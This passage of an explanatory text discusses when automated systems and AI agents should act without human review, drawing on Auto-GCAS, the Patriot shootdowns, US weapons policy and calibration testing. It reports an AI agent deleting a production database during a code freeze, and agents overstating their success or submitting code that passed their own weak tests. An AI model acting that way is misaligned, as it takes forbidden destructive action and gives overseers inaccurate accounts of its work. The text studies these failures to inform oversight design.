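The longer a system waits for an answer, the more harm the delay usually does. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) models this harm as a "wait cost" that rises until a deadline, after which waiting does no further harm. Its example is Electric Elves, a set of software assistants that rescheduled meetings for a research group. In an early version, an assistant that had asked its user a question would wait indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The developers then let assistants act after five minutes without a reply, and one assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.

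The user's silence had made waiting more harmful without making the assistant any more likely to be right. If a mistake would do enough harm, a system should keep waiting after the time limit, or do something less risky in the meantime. Scerri and colleagues let their assistants gain time by postponing a meeting. The postponements also had to be planned, because one assistant in the early version had put off the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. The renewal service could send a week's supply while a request waits for a pharmacist. That would avoid most of the missed doses without risking three months of the wrong tablets.

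### Where the average misleads

The $2,000 cost of a wrong renewal is an average, and very different sets of harms can produce it. Suppose that of every 1,000 wrong renewals, 999 each cause $500 of harm and one kills the patient. If the operator prices a death at $1.5 million, the average is about $2,000. If the price is $10 million, the average is about $10,500, and the threshold for a perfect reviewer rises to 99.95%. Testing the system cannot establish the right price, and paying it would not undo the death. An operator who publishes the threshold should also publish that price.

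A harm that accounts for most of the average may also be too rare to appear in the records. At 80 wrong renewals a year, the service would cause a death about once every twelve years. After three or four years without a death, an operator who relied on its own records would put the average harm at $500 and set the threshold at 99%. The service would then act on requests four times as likely to be wrong as the original threshold allowed.

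Expected cost also does not account for who pays. The service saves the $5, while the patient bears the $2,000. If the service had to pay compensation for only a tenth of the harm, it would count $200 per mistake and act at 97.5% certainty, where the expected harm to patients is $50 per request. Michigan's unemployment agency had an even worse incentive, because its false findings of fraud brought in money.

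Counting all the harm corrects the threshold but still leaves some people worse off for the benefit of others. In the earlier example, skipping reviews saved the service $400,000 but caused 60 patients a total of $120,000 in harm. The service could compensate them and still save money, but without reviews it may not know who they are.

Finally, the formulas treat each mistake as separate, although one unreviewed mistake can cause another. A renewal service may read last quarter's renewal as evidence that the dose is right, and so repeat an error that no pharmacist ever saw. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple model of this. If a is the share of actions that a system takes without review, c_r the cost of reviewing one, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action and β the strength of the propagation, the average cost per action is

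c_r × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + β × a)

Suppose a review costs $5, the expected harm is $2.50, and β is 1. Without propagation, the cheapest policy is to automate everything. With propagation, full automation costs $5 per request, the same as reviewing everything, while automating half costs about $4.38. The model doesn't distinguish between actions, so it can't be used to choose which half to review. But it shows that a threshold calculated case by case can permit too much automatic action when later decisions depend on earlier ones.

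Designers can deal with harms that an average handles badly by taking some actions out of the calculation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) supplements the confidence threshold with a spending limit and a fixed stop for irreversible actions. *Think Before You Act* (2026) likewise requires a human to confirm any irreversible action, even one that appears to comply with every rule. Taken literally, that requirement is too broad, because it would cover sending any email or giving a patient any tablet. The stop makes sense for actions that are both irreversible and serious, so somebody has to judge the two properties together.

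### Five properties to check before using a threshold

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes five properties for deciding how much autonomy to allow AI models that write, defend and test software.

- Consequence is how severe the harm would be if the action were wrong.
- Reversibility is whether someone can undo the action, and how quickly. Ghanem considers it the most important of the five.
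- Time-criticality compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it.
- Verifiability is whether something independent of the acting model can check the result, such as a program with fixed rules.
- Adversarial exposure is whether an opponent can influence the information the system acts on, or whether the action affects the system's own training data or safeguards.

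Exposure to attackers matters even when a system is well calibrated. A 99.9% confidence rating is based on past cases, and an attacker searches for new ones in which the system is confident and wrong.

Ghanem allows full autonomy only when an action can be undone quickly and automatically, its consequences are minor, an independent check exists and exposure is low. An action that fails one of these conditions may still go ahead within limits that people set beforehand, if people audit a sample afterwards. The same arrangement suits urgent actions that someone can undo or independently check. When there is time for review, a person must first approve any action that is hard to reverse or has severe consequences. If the consequences are severe and no independent check is possible, the system may only advise. Only people may change the limits, so a system should never adjust its own threshold.

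Ghanem leaves each organisation to define "low" and "high", so two organisations could rate the same action differently. Ghanem also reports no experiment testing the scheme. The ratings below are illustrative, and two of the three actions are outside software security, the work Ghanem designed the properties for.

| Property | Renewing a statin | Deleting a production database | Blocking a bank card |
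|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Usually minor | Severe | Moderate |
| Reversibility | Good until the patient collects the tablets | Poor without a tested backup | Good |
| Time-criticality | Low | Low | High |
| Verifiability | Partial | Poor | Good, because the bank can ask the customer |
| Adversarial exposure | Low | High if the agent reads text from outsiders | High |
| Suitable arrangement | Act within limits | A person decides | Act within limits |

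Statins lower cholesterol, and a few weeks on the wrong dose rarely do lasting harm. A fixed-rule program can check the patient's other drugs for dangerous interactions, but it will miss any drug that another hospital prescribed and didn't record in the shared file. Because this check is incomplete, the service should act only within limits, using the threshold it calculated from its costs. Warfarin, a blood thinner, would be rated differently because its dose depends on regular blood tests and too high a dose can cause serious bleeding. A pharmacist should approve warfarin renewals beforehand.

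Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which an AI agent on a coding platform deleted a production database, the live data that a running service depends on. It did so during a declared code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. A snapshot saved the data. The vendor then separated live data from development data, improved its means of undoing changes, and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. These measures limited what the agent could do regardless of how certain it was.

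A confidence threshold would have been a poor safeguard here. If a review costs $50 and losing the database costs $1 million, the formula sets the threshold at 99.995%. An agent can easily report that much confidence, but checking whether it is right that often would take records of tens of thousands of comparable deletions. Deletion is also seldom urgent, so waiting for a person to decide does little harm. The agent could help that person by listing the programs that have used the database in the past month.

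Delay can lower the certainty a bank needs before it blocks a card without review. Suppose a wrong block causes the customer $60 of trouble and a review costs $5. If delay cost nothing, the bank should block the card once it is about 92% certain that the card is stolen. But suppose a thief would spend another $40 on average while the case waits for a reviewer. If p is the probability that the card is stolen, blocking at once costs (1 − p) × $60 on average, and asking first costs $5 + p × $40. The two are equal at p = 55%, so the bank should block the card without asking even when theft is only slightly more likely than not.

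That low threshold is acceptable because the bank can text the customer about the suspicious payment and lift a wrong block within minutes. The text is a weaker check if a thief has taken the phone along with the card, so the bank should ask for something the thief is unlikely to have, such as a PIN, before unblocking the card.

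## Acting when there is no time to ask

A bank can reasonably block a card it only half suspects, because waiting could do harm. Sometimes waiting would do far more harm, and nobody is available to ask. A fighter pilot who has blacked out in a dive cannot approve a recovery, and the aircraft may hit the ground within seconds. The need for speed is the strongest argument for automatic action, but it is easy to abuse, because people can shorten a deadline and then cite it as a reason to stop asking for approval.

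### Pulling a fighter out of a dive

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is software that steers an aircraft away from the ground when its pilot has failed to. The US Air Force introduced it on F-16 fighters in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to controlled flight into terrain, which means flying a working aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS*, by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, says the usual causes include blackouts from hard turns, disorientation, and concentrating so closely on a target that the pilot misses everything else. A warning sound would not help an unconscious pilot.

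The software combines the aircraft's position, speed and attitude with a stored map of terrain heights. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled its wings level and then pulled up hard. The software takes the controls only when that path comes within a small margin of the ground. It then flies that maneuver and gives control back to the pilot.

Acting so late keeps false alarms rare. Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, and a system that intervened early would spoil their attack runs and could put them in danger. A pilot who is in control has nearly always started to pull up before the last possible moment, so if the aircraft is still diving then, something is probably wrong with the pilot. In flight tests, pilots no longer considered an automatic recovery a nuisance if it began within about a second and a half of the moment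 when it would have been too late.

According to Air Combat Command, the part of the Air Force responsible for its fighters, one design requirement is that the system should activate only when a ground collision would otherwise occur. The engineers ranked doing no harm and not impeding the pilot above preventing collisions. They accepted that the system would miss some crashes, because pilots would soon switch it off if it interfered with their flying. Engineers kept refining the system after it entered service. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the squadron that had tested it beforehand was still testing fixes for problems found in the field.

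Auto-GCAS needs no action from the pilot but has an override, Defence Blog notes. The pilot can cancel a recovery with a switch on the control stick, but if the pilot is unconscious, the recovery goes ahead. An override is little use to people who don't understand what the automation is doing, as two Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed.

The Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto-GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped create the system and have an interest in a high count, but a save is unusually easy to check because flight data show where the aircraft was heading and whether the pilot had begun to recover. Air & Space Forces Magazine described one save in which a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre and the system rolled the aircraft upright. The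 laboratory's claim that Auto-GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes deserves more caution because it describes what the system could do rather than what it has done.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space.

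Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because the system would fire only once a nuclear war had begun. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and tracks are harder to identify. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began using that mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because those engagements were too fast and complex for a person to control each step. Hawley says this success made the Army complacent.

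The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, found (2005) that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Hawley counts this as two mistakes in 11 engagements, or 18%.

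Patriot's first victims were the crew of a British Tornado bomber returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. As the aircraft began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery's crew saw a missile on their screen coming straight at them. The system sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The battery's crew fired, and their missile killed both people aboard the aircraft.

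The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and its failure to reply to identification signals. The criteria covered such missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a landing aircraft could meet them. The inquiry thought the Army should have limited the criteria to the threat from Iraq. It also concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, which the cockpit instruments did not reveal.

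The Patriot crew had little information and about one minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area, and nobody had loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

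A person decided to fire at the Tornado, so removing automatic mode would not by itself have saved the aircraft. Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The crew checked for an identification signal, but their check and the computer's both failed because they depended on equipment in the aircraft that had broken down.

After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could check a target before Patriot fired. In early April the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the error to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the batteries ordered their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher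 fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile with its own sensor, found a US Navy F/A-18 fighter and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

The Defense Science Board identified three weaknesses behind the incidents. The electronic identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Air defence units did not share enough information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the nine missiles appeared among some 41,000 friendly flights. The board called for more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training.

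The number of friendly flights matters because even a very accurate classifier will make mistakes if it sees enough flights. Suppose a system recognises every real anti-radiation missile but also mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would raise about four false alarms. If the enemy fired one such missile during the campaign, about four of the five alarms would be false. A crew that expected as many deaths from firing on a friendly aircraft as from failing to fire on a missile should fire only if the alarm is more likely right than wrong, so it should not fire on that alarm alone.

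### Why Auto-GCAS has the better case

| | Auto-GCAS | Patriot in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The aircraft's own path and a terrain map that engineers can check beforehand | A radar track, broad criteria and an unreliable identification signal |
| Cost of a false alarm | Usually an interrupted manoeuvre | A destroyed aircraft and its crew |
| Cost of waiting | Almost certainly a crash | Possibly many deaths if the missile is real, and none if it isn't |
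| Who bears the error | Mostly the pilot the system protects | Mostly people in other aircraft |

A false alarm from Auto-GCAS triggers a nearly harmless recovery, though a sudden pull-up could endanger an aircraft flying in close formation. Patriot has no comparably mild response to an incoming missile. Its crew can abort an interceptor in flight, but only if they realise within seconds that they were wrong.

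It also matters that the pilot who suffers a needless recovery is the one the system would save from a crash. F-16 pilots can weigh the two risks for themselves and report nuisance activations. The Tornado's crew had no say in how a Patriot battery classified missiles, and the battery's crew believed that their own lives depended on firing. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that American investigators found no negligence in the Tornado case. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had failed to abort the shot. Hawley thought the recommendation was hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

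The comparison is consistent with automating air defence in some cases. Despite his criticism, Hawley supports a high level of automation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because operators approving each shot would be overwhelmed. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get that authorisation, and Hawley says the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the restriction harmed nobody.

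### American policy on defence against fast attacks

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them.

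The directive waives this senior review for some defensive weapons. An operator must supervise the weapon, and its targets must be objects, not people. It must also defend a base with people in it, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard, against "time-critical or saturation attacks". These are attacks that are very fast or involve many weapons at once. The directive's other rules still apply. The military must test the weapon realistically and design it to stay within the time and area the operator intended. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing.

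This exemption largely matches Hawley's view of when automation is justified, but it would not necessarily have prevented the shootdowns of 2003. A Patriot battery defending a base could qualify for it, and in both cases the crew believed they were firing at a missile. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile, and it had displayed a missile that did not exist before the F/A-18 was hit. Limiting a weapon to certain targets helps only if the weapon can recognise them. The directive does address the confusion over the launchers, because it requires displays to show clearly which actions operators must take and which the system will take by itself.

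"Operator-supervised" can also mean very little. Earlier American policy required air defence systems to remain under "positive human control", and Hawley writes that developers and users thought this required little more than having someone at the controls. To decide whether an operator could really supervise a weapon, an official would need to know how many seconds the operator has, what information arrives in that time, and how often crews stop a wrong shot in exercises.

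The directive's rules may change soon. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, still listed January 2023 as the date of the latest update. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July, described the update as pending and called for clearer definitions. Anyone relying on the 2023 exemption should first check whether a newer text has replaced it.

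*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the update should also cover software that selects targets and assigns weapons to them. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. CSIS says people still apply this definition mainly to drones and munitions, although the decision to strike is increasingly made in the software that directs them. In the F/A-18 case, too, the fatal decision came from the control system before any missile was launched.

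### Why speed has not won the argument for nuclear launch

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then reported four more. The computer gave the alarm its highest reliability rating. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real while the missiles, if they existed, were less than half an hour from their targets.

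Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and had problems. Soviet ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the exhaust of rising missiles.

Petrov's report alone may not have prevented a nuclear war, though people often credit him with preventing one. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm too. He later said he had been far from certain. One correct judgement is also weak evidence of how reliably duty officers catch false alarms. His case does show that a person can add knowledge from outside the system in a few minutes. Petrov could consider whether an attack of that size made sense, whereas the software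 only assessed whether the satellite signals looked like launches.

The case for automating nuclear retaliation is that a leader may have only minutes between a warning and the first explosion, or may already be dead. In 2019 two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed an automated system, arguing that newer weapons were leaving presidents too little time to respond. Such a system might also deter an attack, since killing the country's leaders would not prevent retaliation.

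Launching nuclear missiles in response to a false alarm could kill millions of people, and nobody could recall a ballistic missile after launch. Waiting may also be less dangerous than it appears. A country that keeps some of its missiles on submarines at sea can retaliate after an attack, so it does not have to launch before it knows whether the warning is true. No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so every warning of one so far has been false. Engineers can simulate an attack, but they have no real ones to help them check whether a system that reports 99.9% certainty is right that often.

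The Soviet Union found a way to reduce the time pressure without fully automating the decision to launch. By most accounts, its Perimeter system, built in the 1980s, could pass launch authority to a small crew in a protected bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and the system lost contact with the leadership. Leaders who trusted it had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because a strike that killed them would not prevent retaliation. The system was also dangerous, because the crew would have had to act on the sensor readings.

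Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control of nuclear weapons at their meeting in Lima in November 2024, the first time the two countries had done so together. Their statement is a political commitment with no inspections. It sets no minimum for how much a person must know or how long they must have to decide, and it does not exclude AI from early-warning systems. A president with five minutes to act on a warning that a machine rated as highly likely to be correct would be in much the same position as the Patriot crew, with far more lives at stake.

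### Deadlines that people create

An operator who claims there is no time to ask should explain what sets the deadline and who could extend it. Nobody can extend the deadline in a diving F-16, because the aircraft's speed and height determine when it hits the ground. In the Tornado case, people had created much of the time pressure. The crew had a minute once the alarm appeared, but the Army had months or years before the war to narrow the classification criteria and train crews to recognise false alarms. It could also have waited until the battery's communications equipment arrived before relying on the battery near a busy air base.

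Automatic action can still reflect a great deal of human judgement if people exercise it beforehand. The engineers who built Auto-GCAS had years to decide when it should take the controls, and they asked pilots about this in flight tests. Nobody reviews each case in advance, but this approach is far better than asking a frightened crew to make up for bad criteria in a minute.

Many deadlines in ordinary services result from how the service is designed. If a prescription renewal service opens requests only on the day a patient's tablets run out, every review delays treatment, and the operator can claim that there is no time to consult a pharmacist. Opening requests ten days earlier would give the pharmacist more than a week to review them. The operator should make that change before using the harm from delay as a reason to let the system act automatically.

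Competition creates deadlines that no single side can easily remove. If an opponent fires in two seconds, a commander faces that limit even if it is artificial. CSIS argues that people cannot keep up with the data and pace of future combat, and that Russia is already learning from autonomous systems in Ukraine while the United States deliberates. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also cited the changing pace of war when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

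The argument from speed is serious, but it supports less than its advocates sometimes want. It applies when waiting would cause the slower side a loss it could not recover, such as when a ship is under missile attack. It applies much less to choosing a building to strike tomorrow. If both sides automate to keep up with each other, each may end up with less time and more false alarms, and neither gains a lasting advantage. They could avoid this only by agreeing on limits, as the American and Chinese presidents began to do for nuclear weapons.

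CSIS also notes that jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator. The drone then cannot request human review even when there is time for it. A drone that loses contact on the way to a target could often turn back or circle until the link returns. Some missions would fail, but the drone would not kill anyone by mistaking a bus for a military truck. CSIS recommends that the American military begin experimenting with such systems in training and exercises, where it controls the environment and can study failures before using them in combat.

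## Testing whether the system's certainty can be trusted

When nobody is available to ask, an operator has to rely on the system's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. A threshold on that estimate protects patients only if the estimate is well calibrated. The operator can check its calibration before granting permission by running the system on cases with known answers.

### Comparing the label with known answers

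For the renewal service, the operator could take 10,000 past requests that were not used to build the system. Pharmacists work out the right answer to each one without seeing the service's conclusions. The service then processes the same requests, and the operator records each conclusion, its confidence rating and whether the service would have acted. The operator groups the requests by confidence rating and compares each group's rating with its accuracy. If the service rated 1,000 requests at 99% and got 970 right, it is overconfident by two percentage points at that level.

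The known answers used to test the system need as much care as the system itself. If the pharmacists who provide them see only the record that the service can read, they will miss the same hospital kidney result that the service misses, and the test will count a dangerous renewal as correct.

The test should measure ranking as well as calibration. Ranking is how reliably right conclusions get higher ratings than wrong ones. A service that is right about 99% of all requests could rate every one of them at 99%. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its ratings would be useless for deciding which requests a pharmacist should see. The usual measure of ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen right conclusion has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ratings score 50% on average, and perfect ranking scores 100%.

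An operator can often repair calibration with little effort by replacing each stated rating with the accuracy measured at that rating in the test. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the ratings of language-model agents were useful for ranking but too high to read as probabilities without such a correction. The correction cannot repair poor ranking. If right and wrong conclusions get the same ratings, the corrected ratings will all sit near the average accuracy, and a high threshold will not separate the right conclusions from the wrong ones.

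### Trading coverage for fewer errors

In *selective prediction*, a system answers some cases and declines the rest. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) traces the idea to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. In 1970, Chow analysed how a system's errors fall as it rejects more cases. Chow chose the threshold for rejecting a case from the costs of errors and rejections. *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) notes that later researchers found the cost of a rejection too hard to quantify in many settings, so they compared error rates with coverage, the share of cases the system answers.

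Suppose the test of the renewal service produced these results.

| Threshold | Requests settled | Coverage | Wrong | Error rate among settled cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 3,000 | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 99.9% | 5,000 | 50% | 2 | 0.04% |
| 99.75% | 8,000 | 80% | 8 | 0.10% |
| 99% | 9,000 | 90% | 14 | 0.16% |
| None | 10,000 | 100% | 94 | 0.94% |

Lowering the threshold from 99.75% to 99% raises the overall error rate only from 0.10% to 0.16%, but six of the 1,000 additional requests the system settles are wrong. The change saves $5,000 in reviews and does $12,000 of harm, if pharmacists would have caught all six errors. Lowering the threshold from 99.9% to 99.75% also adds six errors, but it settles another 3,000 requests and saves $15,000. This test therefore supports the threshold calculated from the costs, 99.75%.

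*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to set the trade-off. The operator can cap the error rate and let the system settle as many cases as the cap allows, or fix the coverage and accept the lowest error rate that allows. A clinic that can review only 2,000 requests will be tempted to fix coverage at 80%. If the requests then get harder, errors will rise while the workload stays the same. Capping the error rate is safer for automatic action, because the system then escalates more cases when they get harder.

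Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, capped the error rate of software that labels photographs by letting it decline some of them. In a standard test, the software answered on almost 60% of the images, and they could guarantee with 99.9% probability that its error rate on those was at most 2%. The scoring was lenient, since an answer counted as wrong only if the right label was missing from the software's five best guesses.

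### Choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee

A system can have a low error rate in a test by luck. *Learn then Test* (2021) gives a general method for limiting the chance that a lucky result misleads the operator. A simple version for the renewal service has five steps.

1. The operator sets a limit on the error rate among settled cases, here 0.2%, and decides how much risk of being misled to accept, here 5%.
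2. The operator lists the candidate thresholds from strictest to loosest, before looking at any results.
3. Starting with the strictest, the operator calculates how likely the test was to turn up so few errors if the true error rate were 0.2%.
4. If that probability is 5% or less, the threshold passes and the operator tries the next one. At the first failure, the operator stops.
5. The service uses the loosest threshold that passed.

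At a certainty threshold of 99.99%, a true error rate of 0.2% would produce about six errors in 3,000 settled requests. The test found none, which would happen by luck about 0.2% of the time, so this threshold passes. The 99.9% threshold also passes easily, with two errors where ten would be expected. At 99.75%, the test found eight errors instead of the expected 16. A result this low would happen by luck about 2% of the time, so this threshold passes too. At 99%, the test found 14 errors instead of 18, and a result this low would happen by luck about 21% of the time. This threshold fails, so the operator stops and uses 99.75%.

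The 99% threshold fails even though its measured error rate, 0.16%, is below the limit, because a service whose true error rate was at the limit would do that well in about one test in five.

The operator can now claim that, with a probability of at least 95%, the true error rate among settled cases is no more than 0.2%. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), this kind of control works however good or bad the underlying model is. With a poor model, the guarantee still holds but the system settles fewer cases, and with a very poor one, no threshold passes. The order of the steps matters, though, because an operator who tries fifty thresholds and keeps the most convenient one that passes may well have picked one that passed by luck.

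A related method, conformal risk control, gives a weaker guarantee. It keeps the error rate below the limit on average over all the test samples the operator might have drawn, so the threshold set from any one sample may still allow an error rate above the limit. Someone who will grant a permission based on one test should prefer the stronger guarantee.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 0.2% limit applies to settled cases as a group, so a patient cannot conclude that her own renewal has at most a 0.2% chance of being wrong. The guarantee would hold even in the earlier example, where 6.4% of settled renewals for patients just out of hospital were wrong. An operator who knows of such a group should test it separately.

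The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the test cases. It no longer holds if the service starts handling a new drug, the hospital changes its record system, or the supplier updates the model. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) illustrates how much a change can matter. Sánchez asked flagship models from six AI companies 41 questions about invented financial documents. When the models had only the documents that contained the answers, they were right 83% to 89% of the time. When he put the same documents in a folder full of irrelevant ones, accuracy fell to between 67.5% and 80.5%, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro losing almost 18 percentage points. A threshold tested only on the relevant documents could not have been relied on for the full folder, even though the questions were identical.

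The study is small, its only author works for a company in the field, and an audit found that several of its conclusions depended on how the software graded answers. Still, the direction of the result is unsurprising, and operators can address the problem with little effort. They should draw test cases from the same disorderly records the system will process in use.

### How language models decide when to escalate

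Many AI agents have no explicit threshold. A language model reads the case, reaches a conclusion and then decides, in words, whether to act on it or request human review. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who derived the threshold formula, also found a way to measure the threshold such a model applies in practice.

The test covered eight models from four families and used records of real human decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each case came with a hint stating how accurate a simple prediction rule was for cases of that kind, such as 91% for loan applicants with high credit scores. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

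Varying the stated accuracy showed how each model's escalation rate fell as its reasons for confidence grew. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to the results and took the accuracy at which the model escalated half the time as its implied threshold. For OpenAI's GPT-5-mini this was 53%, so it usually acted on predictions little better than chance. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was over 100%, meaning the fitted escalation rate stayed above half even for a hint that was always right. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious. The smaller of two Qwen models had a threshold of 56% and the larger 81%, while the smaller GPT-5 model had a threshold of 91%, compared with 53% for GPT-5-mini. A straight line is a rough fit, since some models' escalation rates rose and fell irregularly, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large.

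When the researchers removed the hint, a model's escalation rate depended on its own estimate of its accuracy, which they inferred from the earlier line. Models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments. An operator who tested it on a mixture of the two might have wrongly judged it well calibrated.

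Instructions helped some models choose between acting and escalating. If a mistake is four times as bad as an escalation, a system should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. Telling the smaller Qwen model this ratio raised its share of correct choices from 62.0% to 63.9%. Letting it reason at length without the ratio made no difference, but doing both raised the share to 78.8%. With both, GPT-5-mini reached 87.1%, but it still chose wrongly in about one case in eight, even though it was told how accurate each prediction was.

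Further training appeared to work much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained the smaller Qwen model on worked examples that took the accuracy from the hint and calculated whether acting or escalating would cost less. The model then chose correctly almost every time, even for films, which were not in its training. Without the hint, its score fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% at the cost ratio of four, where the decision is most sensitive to the exact accuracy. The model still did the calculation correctly but used a made-up accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%.

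The training had taught the model to use an accuracy figure, but the model still had no sound way to produce one. In most real uses, nobody supplies that figure with each case. An operator who has measured accuracy for each kind of case might as well apply the formula in ordinary software outside the model, where the threshold is known.

### Whether newer agents can predict their own success

The eight models in that experiment are no longer the strongest, and the tasks were simple predictions. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied more capable agents on 100 difficult programming tasks. After an agent finished a task, a second copy of the same model read the work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

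| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Ranking (50% is guessing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

The last column is the most discouraging. Recalibration almost eliminated GPT-5.2-Codex's overconfidence, but its ranking was so weak that the corrected estimates could vary little from 35%, and no sensible threshold would settle any of the tasks. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs lowered its estimates and, for Claude and Gemini, seemed to improve the ranking, though 100 tasks are too few to be sure. Agreement between the models was also unreliable. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates before the work began, all three models made the same prediction about whether the agent would succeed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

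Newer models write better programs but do not reliably judge how good those programs are. *AgentTime* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores on a programming test by 20 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, also overestimated its scores. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its own, often by more than ten points, but on one task where these two newer models scored 7% and 14.5%, both estimated about 70%. An operator who kept correcting for Opus 4.8's overestimates after switching to Opus 5 would usually have made the error worse. Each new version of a model therefore needs its own calibration test.

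The largest recent test is Cuadron and Gupta's *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which covers ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent worked through chains of 20 programming requests, starting each request from the code the previous one had left, without being told whether its earlier work was right. On average, the agents completed 95% of the requests when given them individually, but only 51% of the chains. They submitted work once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed a mistake, and a request that started from broken code failed about twice as often. Models asked to judge whether a finished piece of code was correct were right 53% of the time.

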